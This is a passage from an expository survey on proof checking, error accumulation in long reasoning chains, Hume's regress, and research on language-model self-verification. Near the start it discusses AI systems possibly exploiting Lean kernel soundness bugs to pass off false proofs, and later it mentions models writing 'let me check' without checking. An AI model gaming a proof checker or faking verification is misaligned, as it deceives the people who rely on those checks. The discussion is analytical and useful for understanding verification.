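Paulson, writing just after the Collatz incident, knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught every bug Selsam found. This only partly answers Paulson, because Selsam was looking for faults in the kernel. The results show that nanoda would have stopped a false proof, but not that it has ever stopped one that anyone believed. Paulson also prefers kernels built on abstract types, which avoid using memory to store proofs, but he acknowledges that soundness bugs have turned up in Isabelle too.

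All the bugs in de Moura's postmortem require special code that sends definitions straight to the kernel, so an ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger one by accident. But an AI system might exploit a bug because that is easier than finding a proof. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. The LessWrong post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* notes that anyone who reviewed Kumar's disproof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat, but its author bets that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI.

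### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. They announced it as complete in 1983, but it still had a gap. Filling it took another 1,221 pages, published in 2004.

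In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a complete Lean version. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. Most of the errors they found in the published proof were minor, such as typos, wrong table entries and missing assumptions, but in 34 places they had to depart notably from the published argument.

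The most serious case was the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which classifies unbalanced groups. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines these groups using involutions, the symmetries that cancel themselves out when repeated. For each involution t, the symmetries that commute with t form a smaller group, C. A normal subgroup is one that can be factored out of a group. The whole group is unbalanced if, for some t, the largest normal subgroup of C with an odd number of elements is not contained in the largest such subgroup of the whole group.

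John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem relied on a false assertion. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), identifies a counterexample, the group PSL₂(49), which has 58,800 elements. Axiom repaired the argument with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, by proving a new theorem based on Solomon's 1976 work. The Unbalanced Group Theorem, a central part of the classification, was true, but its proof had been faulty for 40 years.

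### What the Lean check leaves open

Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every logical step. But the final statement is part of an AI-generated library, and understanding it requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

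This evidence reveals some mistakes better than others. If a wrong definition left a sporadic group off the list, "every finite simple group is on the list" would be false, and no proof of it should pass. But a definition that let extra groups onto the list would make the statement easier to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof. So a person still has to read the definitions, though 5,600 lines is far less to read than 15,000 pages.

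AI systems often make mistakes when translating statements into formal language. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that translates theorems from computer science into Lean. Nearly all of its 143 translations compiled, but only about 57–62% kept the original meaning. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard counts around 38 whose code does not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

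The formal proof may also differ from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, does not correspond to the written argument. Such a mismatch would not affect the truth of the theorem if the formal statement is faithful, but it would matter to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse its steps. Similarly, Axiom's check establishes the classification theorem by a corrected route and does not certify the original 15,000 pages.

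Proofs of this size are also difficult to recheck. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Eleven days before Axiom's release, de Moura wrote that the current method of running external checkers does not scale to the largest Lean projects. The developers are working on more compact export formats and incremental checkers.

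## Long chains of inference: how errors accumulate and what re-checking repairs

Most reasoning has no proof checker to reject bad steps. Someone adding a long column of figures has a small chance of making a mistake at every line, and so does a language model at every step of a long task. Either can recheck the work, but only with the same abilities that produced it. How much rechecking helps depends largely on which errors are missed again.

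### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose a chain has 1,000 steps, and each step is correct with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The probability that all the steps are correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, the same as in the earlier example of the agent that modified itself a thousand times.

If a checker finds and repairs 90% of the errors, only one step in 10,000 stays wrong, and the chance of a wholly correct chain rises to 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90. A second check that repairs 90% of the remaining errors raises it to 0.99.

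Shared errors put a limit on this. Suppose that for 30% of the errors, whatever misled the reasoner also misleads the checker. Every check misses them, so three steps in 10,000 stay wrong however often the checker goes over the work. The chance of a wholly correct chain can then never exceed 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.74:

| Number of checks | No shared errors | 30% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
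| 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.74 |

Reducing shared errors from 30% to 10% of all errors would raise the limit to 0.90, which no amount of extra checking could do. The limit falls as chains get longer. With 30% of errors shared, it is about 0.05 for a chain of 10,000 steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to calculate the longest chain a reasoner can complete with a given chance of success. The number of steps is ln(s)/ln(p), where s is the chance of success and p is the accuracy of each step. For a 50% chance of success, a reasoner with 99% accuracy can complete about 69 steps, one with 99.9% about 693, and one with 99.99% about 6,930. Improving accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it lets the reasoner complete chains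 ten times as long.

### What the figures assume

The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If errors cluster in certain chains, more chains are wholly correct at the same average error rate. Suppose that one problem in ten confuses the reasoner, who then gets 1% of the steps wrong, and that the other nine cause no errors. The average error rate is still one in a thousand, but at least 90% of the chains are wholly correct, however long they are. Without assuming independence, we know only that the chance of an error somewhere in the chain is at most the sum of the chances at each step. For 100 steps that sum is 0.1, so the chain is wholly correct with probability at least 0.9. For 1,000 steps the sum is 1, so this bound no longer gives any information.

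One error can also make others more likely. This doesn't affect the figure of 0.37, because a chain with one error has already failed, but it leaves the checker with more to repair.

The figure of 0.90 for a single check holds only if every repair is right. If a fifth of the repairs are wrong, it falls to about 0.76. False alarms can do more harm. If the checker flags one correct step in 1,000 and half of its replacements for those steps are wrong, the figure is 0.55. Further rounds of checking never raise it above about 0.57, because each round adds new mistakes. If the checker flags one correct step in 500, the figure is 0.33, which is worse than not checking at all.

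All these figures are for reasoning that is correct throughout, and the chance of a correct answer may be higher.

### Hume's regress

David Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that the rules of mathematics are certain but people misapply them. Anyone who reaches a conclusion should therefore also consider how often they have reasoned wrongly before. Hume applied this even to the simplest sums. If a single addition were certain, he argued, every addition would be, and so would the total of the longest column. Since nobody is certain of a long total, no single addition is quite certain either.

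The trouble begins when the reasoner considers this judgement about their own reliability. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, illustrates the regress with a quadratic equation:

1. The reasoner concludes that the only positive solution is 16.
2. Their record suggests that they get 95% of such equations right, so they become 95% confident.
3. Their estimate of 95% could be mistaken, so they must allow for that.
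4. The allowance could be mistaken too, and so on without end.

Hume thought each new doubt must reduce the original confidence, and that endless reductions would bring any finite quantity to nothing. He concluded that if people followed reason alone, they would end in "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

But a quantity can be reduced endlessly without approaching zero. The product of one half, three quarters, seven eighths, fifteen sixteenths and so on approaches about 0.29, because the factors approach one so quickly. Thomas Reid made an objection of this kind in 1785. Robert Fogelin replied on Hume's behalf that the chance of error may never fall below some fixed amount. If that amount is 1%, for example, no factor is above 0.99 and the product does shrink to zero. Millican finds this reply reasonable, because people who keep judging their own judgements soon reach questions on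 which they are far from certain.

A better objection is that multiplication is the wrong calculation, because it counts the answer as wrong whenever a higher judgement is wrong. Someone who has misjudged their own reliability may still have solved the equation. Suppose that each judgement has a 95% chance of being right if the judgement above it is right, and a 50% chance if it isn't. With one level of doubt, confidence in the answer is 95%. With two levels it is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 92.8%, and with three it is about 91.7%. Each new level lowers confidence by less than half as much as the one before, and confidence never falls below about 90.9%.

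Hume's conclusion holds for some chains. Suppose people pass a yes-or-no message along a line, and each has a 5% chance of reversing it. After ten people the message is about 67% likely to be right, and as the line grows this figure approaches 50%, which leaves a listener with no opinion. Millican suggests that Hume may have thought of repeated checking as like a chain of testimony. Checking is usually more like hearing from more witnesses. If ten independent witnesses who are each right only 51% of the time all support a claim that was at even odds, its probability rises to about 60%.

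Reid also pointed out that a favourable check should make people more confident. Suppose an error in the equation would cost $1,000. A person who is 95% reliable should be willing to pay up to $50 to insure against it. If they check their records and find they are 97% reliable, the insurance is worth only $30. Hume himself observed that a mathematician grows more confident each time he goes over a proof, and even more confident when his friends approve of it.

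The philosopher Ted Morris defends the regress because stopping at any particular level would be arbitrary. Millican answers that reason never obliged anyone to go on, which seems right. To judge their estimate of 95%, the reasoner would need a record of how accurate such estimates have been. Few people have one, and almost nobody has one for the level above. Without that information, a doubt gives no reason to move from 95% to any other particular figure. Even if the records existed, they would be more likely to change the price of the insurance than the solution to the equation.

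*Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise* defends Hume in a different way. It argues that he understood reasoning as a chain of ideas linked in the mind and did not think of probabilities as numbers attached to statements, so objections based on the probability calculus misrepresent his argument. This reading may be fairer to Hume, but it makes the argument harder to apply to anyone whose confidence comes in numerical degrees. In any case, Hume did not expect people to lose their beliefs. He wrote that after a couple of rounds the mind has to strain to follow the doubts, and they lose their influence. He concluded that belief depends more on feeling and custom than on reasoning.

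### Confidence in each step and in the whole

In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described the preface paradox, in which an author believes every statement in a carefully researched book but admits in the preface that the book must contain mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable, yet the statements and the admission cannot all be true, so the author has inconsistent beliefs and can see that they are inconsistent.

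The author is not being inconsistent if beliefs come in degrees. Someone can be 99.9% confident of each of 1,000 independent statements and 37% confident that they are all true, as the laws of probability require. David Christensen concluded in 2004 that logic constrains degrees of belief, and that full beliefs need not all be consistent. Another response is that the author should not fully believe the individual statements, but then people would be entitled to very few full beliefs. Either way, an argument that uses all 1,000 statements as premises is much weaker than any one of them.

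A long proof from a single premise avoids this problem, because if every step is valid, the conclusion is at least as probable as the premise. But the reasoner may have made a mistake. Joshua Schechter argued in 2013 that this possibility undermines the common principle that anyone who competently deduces a conclusion from a justified belief is justified in believing the conclusion. If the principle held for every step, it would hold for a thousand steps in a row. Yet someone who knows that they make, on average, one mistake in a thousand steps should think they have probably made one, even if they haven't.

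Christensen describes someone who solves a logic puzzle correctly, then learns that they had taken a drug that ruins most people's reasoning about such puzzles without their noticing. He argues that they should become less confident of their answer, even though it follows from the facts of the puzzle. But the laws of probability require them to be certain that it follows. A reasoner who has made no mistake may therefore have to choose between obeying those laws and taking evidence of their own fallibility seriously.

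Long proofs also depend on memory, since nobody still has line 12 in mind at line 1,000. Roderick Chisholm inferred that a long proof relies partly on evidence about the past, namely that one remembers having proved the earlier lines. Tyler Burge replied in 1993 that memory normally preserves an earlier result along with its justification, without adding a premise about the reasoner's past. In his view, people are entitled to rely on memory in this way unless they have a reason for doubt. If Burge is right, a proof doesn't need an additional argument that the reasoner's memory is reliable, so Hume's regress does not start automatically. But the entitlement does not make memory more accurate, and the length of a thousand-line proof is an ordinary reason for doubt.

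### Vouching for a faculty by using it

Reid remarked that it would be ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. Philosophers call an argument for the reliability of a faculty "epistemically circular" if accepting its premises requires relying on that faculty. In Jonathan Vogel's example from 2000, a driver never checks whether her fuel gauge works. She reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable, but she would have inferred the same if it were broken.

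William Alston argued in 1986 that using a faculty's results to argue that the faculty is reliable is not circular in the usual sense, because the conclusion is not among the premises. If the faculty is reliable, its results are justified and can support the conclusion that it is reliable. But the argument looks the same if the faculty is unreliable, so it doesn't help anyone find out whether the faculty is reliable.

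Using a faculty to check itself is worthless only if the check could not have come out differently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a total is wrong, and the person who calculated it adds up the figures again in a way that would reveal 70% of errors and repeat the other 30%. If the totals agree, the chance of an error falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.90), or about 3%. Adding the figures a third time in the same way leaves it at 3%. The driver's check would repeat every error, so it should not change her confidence.

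Re-checking by a different method can reduce the proportion of errors that the check shares with the original, even if the same person does both. Hume noted that merchants rely on the structure of their accounts as well as the accountant's skill. He probably meant double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction in two places so that most slips make the totals disagree.

### Language models on long tasks

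Researchers can measure these effects in language models by repeating a task many times and changing what the model sees of its earlier work. Sinha and colleagues chose a task that required almost no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result without writing out any working. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate were constant, it would make a mistake on at least one turn in 22 on average.

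In fact the error rate rose as the task went on. This could have been because the models had more text to keep track of, or because the text contained their own mistakes. To find out which, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When the invented answers were all correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) were still almost perfectly accurate. The more errors the researchers inserted, the more mistakes the models made, an effect the researchers call "self-conditioning". Larger models coped better with long texts but were still vulnerable to self-conditioning.

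Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct answers rather than plausible continuations of the text, or because they do not receive their working from previous turns. Removing old turns also helped models that do not reason at length, but this is possible only because the task requires nothing from earlier turns except the latest total.

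Telling the models to recalculate the whole total at every turn worked less well. Some Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra calculations filled their context windows, and their accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models whole lists of words at once and measured the longest list each model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors are independent, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 words and Gemini one in 540. Models that answered without any working could not handle more than about six words.

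### Voting at every step

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one error per thousand moves would make about a thousand errors over that many moves.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed the task with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length. Each run of the model handled a single move. It saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. They repeated this for each move, counting each answer as one vote, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

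Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999, requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only a few more votes per step.

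The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This depended on different runs making different mistakes. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two runs of the model never failed on the same move. Errors were less independent when the model produced very long or badly formatted answers. Such answers seemed to be a sign that its reasoning had gone wrong, so Meyerson and colleagues discarded them instead of trying to repair them. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

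The vote is a form of self-verification, since every voter is the same model. Voting helped much less when Sinha and colleagues tried it with Gemma3 12B in the running-total experiment, probably because the model could still see its old mistakes, whereas each run in the Hanoi system started afresh. The Hanoi system had the right strategy from the start, so its result shows that a model can carry out a very long plan reliably, but not that it can devise one.

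### Steps that a model consistently gets wrong

The formula also shows that voting fails when the model's usual answer is wrong. If the model gets a step right only 40% of the time, the right answer has a 23% chance of being the first to lead by three votes. Requiring a ten-vote lead reduces that chance to less than 2%, because more votes make the usual answer more likely to win.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such steps in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. It has n red and n blue pieces on a row with one empty space, and the player must swap the two sides by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 195 for n = 13. As in the Hanoi experiment, the model knew the strategy and made each move in a separate run. It almost never failed on most moves, but failed more than half the time on a few. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to lose a piece when copying a long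 row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one.

Their method, LEAD, first asks for several independent answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model plans eight moves ahead, starting both from the current position and from the one before. LEAD ignores plans that contradict the moves already made and takes a vote among the rest. The table gives the percentage of attempts that solved the whole puzzle:

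| Model | n | Voting on single moves | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 0 | 60 |

LEAD works because an error on one route to a position may not occur on another. GPT-5.2 got the hardest move for n = 15 right only half the time when it started from that position, but every time in the sample when it started two moves earlier and planned ahead. The checker is still the same model, but the different route makes it less likely to repeat the mistake. But LEAD used much more text than voting on single moves, nearly five times as much for o4-mini at n = 13 and about 21 times as much for GPT-5.2 at n = 17.

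Different models also had trouble with largely different moves, so if several models voted, they would probably share fewer errors than copies of one model would. Pushkin and Abbé suggested this but did not test it.

GPT-5.2 is newer than o4-mini and could solve larger puzzles, but voting still failed on some of its moves. Stronger models have appeared since, so these limits are probably out of date. The experiments also did not allow tools, which newer systems use routinely. Lean's kernel, for example, checked the AI agents' work on the classification of finite simple groups. Even in Checkers Jumping, a short program that counted the pieces after each move would have caught the most common error.

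## Language models judging their own reasoning

Voting and replanning compare a model's attempts with each other. A more direct check is to show a model a finished answer and ask whether it is correct. This is self-verification when the same model wrote the answer, and it helps only if the model accepts its correct answers more often than its incorrect ones.

### Verifier gain

Suppose a model, the solver, answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A verifier, which may be the same model or a different one, then accepts or rejects each answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define "verifier gain" as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the solver's accuracy. Here are three possible verifiers:

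| Verifier | Right answers accepted (of 60) | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | Share of accepted answers that are right | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0 points |
| Lenient | 57 | 32 | 64% | 4 points |
| Strict | 48 | 8 | 86% | 26 points |

A verifier's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. If a solver gets 60 of 100 answers right, a verifier that accepts every answer gives the right verdict on 60 of them, but it doesn't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. If the solver were 95% accurate, the same verifier would be right 95% of the time and no more useful.

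The usual way to use a verifier is to have the solver try again whenever the verifier rejects an answer. If every attempt at every question had the same 60% chance of being right, the strict verifier would eventually raise accuracy to 86%. But if the solver always got the same 40 questions wrong, it would keep giving wrong answers until the verifier accepted one, and accuracy would stay at 60%. Lu and colleagues tested retrying with 144 pairs of solvers and verifiers. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and predicted it better with ten attempts allowed than with three.

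### Verifiers from the same family

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models as solvers on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, competition mathematics and general knowledge. They compared kinds of verification using 21 of these models, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Gains from verification were smallest when models verified their own answers, somewhat larger when they verified answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they verified answers from another family. The more a solver's answers resembled those the verifier would have given, the smaller the gain.

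Models that were better at solving problems also judged answers more accurately overall. But they were more likely to accept wrong answers that they or related models had produced, so they gained no more from self-verification than weaker models did.

One explanation from Lu and colleagues is that newer reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. The researchers searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already corrected the errors it can detect gains little from checking again. This would also explain why checking by a model from another family still helps, since most of the remaining errors would be ones the solver cannot detect.

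However, a model may write "let me check" without checking anything. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses suggesting that most such passages are "fake verification", with little effect on the final answer. The 21 models are also small or old by current standards, and the largest has 72 billion parameters.

### Errors that the verifier shares

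A model may gain little from checking its own answers either because it is especially bad at spotting its own errors or because those errors would fool any verifier. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations in *Verification Mirage*. They had six open models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters each, answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and with no indication of which model had written them. The analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the verifiers were and how convincing each model's errors were.

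All six models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a verifier accepts 60% of comparable wrong answers from other models, its odds of accepting one are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.32 raises those odds to about 3.5, so the verifier would accept 78% of its own wrong answers. With a ratio of 8.53, it would accept 93%.

Since the verifiers did not know who had written the answers, the most likely cause is that whatever misled a model about an image the first time misled it again. Jin and colleagues support this with a test in which they hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again from scratch. In 79% of cases, it repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it. Feeding the verdicts back to the model did not help much either. After five rounds, 67–96% of the initially wrong answers,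 depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the verifier's approval, and the model had corrected no more than 6%.

The same models did better with a narrower question. In Jin and colleagues' method, the model answers again without seeing its original answer, then turns the disagreement between the two into a neutral question about the image. For example, if the two answers place a shadow in different lungs, the question is which lung it is in. A fresh run of the model answers that question without seeing either earlier answer, and the model keeps the original answer only if the new observation supports it. The method's rate of accepting wrong answers was 14.6 percentage points lower than that of the best alternative that judged without seeing the original answer.

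A simpler version of the check caught 24% of the wrong answers the verifier had accepted, but it also discarded 12% of the right ones. It could act only when the two answers disagreed, which probably explains why it missed most of the errors. Medical images also seem unusually hard. In a separate comparison, five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical benchmarks than on general ones.

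### The same error under a different label

A model may also fail to correct an error that it is perfectly able to recognise. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing identical errors in two positions. In one version, the user's message asks for 1 + 1 and adds "The answer is 3." In the other, the user asks only the question, and the same wrong sentence appears as the beginning of the model's own reply. Tsui then let the model continue and calculated its "blind spot":

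1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's, but only 28% of the time when the error is in its own reply, has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model.

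Lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap, because the error is the same in both positions. Tsui attributes the gap to training data. Developers train ordinary chat models mostly on polished answers, and the typical example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "hold on". Examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 of these examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training.

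Models that reason at length had a small or even negative blind spot, so the problem has probably shrunk a great deal in current systems. The blind spot also accounts for only a small part of the errors that models make naturally. When Tsui moved mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest wherever they appeared, as one would expect of shared errors.

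Tsui also looked for a mechanism in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. He recorded each network's internal activity at the end of an error, once with the error in the user's message and once with it in the model's reply, and averaged the difference across problems. Subtracting this average difference while the model processed an error in its own reply made it correct the error more often. A difference calculated from one set of problems also worked on others, whereas random changes of the same size generally had little effect. But adding "Wait" hardly changed the activity in the direction of this difference, so "Wait" must work some other way.

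Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a more general theory in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They treat an error as a disturbance in the network's internal state, and the number ρ describes whether it grows or shrinks as the model keeps writing. According to the theory, a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, and a word like "Wait" overcomes it exactly when the word's relative strength exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

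The theory is inconsistent. When ρ is at least 1, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word that affects the network at all should be enough, but Tsui found that "But" and "However" work less well than "Wait". The proof also reaches the opposite condition, that the word's strength must be below the threshold. And the theory relies on a difference between errors that enter as text and errors that arise inside the network, but Tsui inserted the errors as text in both positions. His own account is less ambitious and better supported.

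### Noticing an error and repairing it

A model that leaves an error in place may have failed to notice it, or may have noticed it but been unable to fix it. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested noticing and fixing errors separately in four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models solved mathematics problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the correct solutions, then located the first mistake in each of 2,017 faulty attempts.

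The models' stated confidence gave almost no indication of their mistakes. At the step with the first mistake, their average stated confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. It fell by ten points or more at about 9% of mistakes for Llama and at fewer than 2% for the other three. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence ranked a sound step above a faulty one only 50–56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

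Theron then rewrote the confidence figure at the faulty step and let the model continue. Recovery rates were 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points higher with a figure of 10% than with 95%, so the models could repair some of their errors when the text expressed doubt. But doubt about a sound step made them abandon good reasoning and cut their success rate by up to 22.8 points. If a correct warning helps as much as a false one hurts, warnings improve results only when more than half of them are correct. The models' own confidence was far too inaccurate to supply such warnings, although a percentage written after each step may be a poor measure of whether a model has detected an error.

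In *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026), the warnings come from a computer algebra system instead. While a model writes, a program picks out equations, and the algebra system calculates both sides for sample values of the variables. This takes about a fortieth of a second. If the two sides differ, the program deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty line, adds a note that the line is wrong, and lets the model continue. The note gives the two conflicting values but not the correct derivation.

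Accuracy on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma 4 12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for a smaller Qwen3 model. The models wrote only 6–7% more text. Accuracy improved on answers where the program flagged an equation and hardly changed on the others.

This is external verification, since the algebra system does not depend on the model, but the model makes the repair. The results therefore agree with Theron's finding that models can often fix errors they fail to notice. The check covers only one kind of mistake, because it tests each equation in isolation. It would catch "12 − 5 = 8", but if the model misread the problem and correctly calculated 12 − 4, the equation would pass.

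### Training a model to judge itself

Models can also learn to notice more errors. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, some to solve mathematics problems and others only to judge whether their own solutions were right. The table shows their average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, their average answer length in tokens (words or parts of words), and how accurately they judged another model's solutions before and after training.

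| Model size | Trained to | Accuracy in solving | Tokens per answer | Accuracy in judging, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Solve | 20.2% | 1,604 | 45.6% → 46.0% |
| 1.5 billion | Judge | 21.7% | 1,227 | 45.6% → 62.3% |
| 3 billion | Solve | 28.5% | 3,273 | 59.8% → 55.2% |
| 3 billion | Judge | 29.5% | 1,936 | 59.8% → 65.7% |
| 7 billion | Solve | 38.9% | 4,458 | 64.5% → 68.8% |
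| 7 billion | Judge | 38.4% | 1,152 | 64.5% → 69.5% |

Practice at solving problems did little to improve the two smaller models' judgement. Training all three models to judge solutions made them about as good at solving problems as direct practice did, and they used much less text. Chen and colleagues think the models trained to judge detect errors more reliably and so make fewer unnecessary checks. They also report that these models became better at judging their own solutions.

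This is good evidence that poor self-verification is not a fixed property of language models. But the training depends on external verification, because a program has to compare each solution with a known answer and give the model feedback on whether its verdict was right. It is not yet clear how well the skill carries over to problems without known answers. The advantage in judging also shrank from 16 percentage points for the smallest model to less than one for the largest, so the results provide little evidence about what the same training would do for a frontier model.

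### Checking advanced mathematics

Research problems have no answer key, and a proof can reach a true conclusion by a bad argument. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models check such work, using 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. Human experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, depended on an earlier mistake, or lacked adequate justification.

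Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as checkers. They averaged the share of correct steps that a checker accepted and the share of wrong steps that it rejected, so a checker that accepted everything would score 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 70.6%. The weaker general-purpose models scored close to 50% because they accepted nearly every step, and two small models built to check steps scored about 40%.

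Gemini caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's mistakes may be harder for any model to catch, rather than Gemini missing them because it makes the same errors when judging. The difference was clearer for correct steps, where Gemini accepted 93% of its own but only 85% of GPT-5's.

Pandit and colleagues also conclude that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing it, because each of the three models judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a checker can match the solver's score without detecting any errors. If six steps out of ten are correct, a checker that accepts all ten judges six of them correctly. To exceed that score, it only has to reject more incorrect steps than correct ones. The three models usually did this, so their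 checks have some value, but that doesn't show that checking is easier.

Reasoning at length raised the score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B from 61 to 75 on a related measure. Taking a vote among up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought no real improvement, probably because the quick judgements tended to miss the same errors.

A stricter procedure can make the checker work through each step. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, had GPT-5.4 write out every step of a proof in more detail. For each step, the model had to list what it took from elsewhere in the proof and which outside theorems it used, with a source or a proof for each theorem. It accepted a proof only if every step passed. Sun compared this with simpler methods on 21 research-level proofs that experts had already assessed, and averaged the results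 over three trials:

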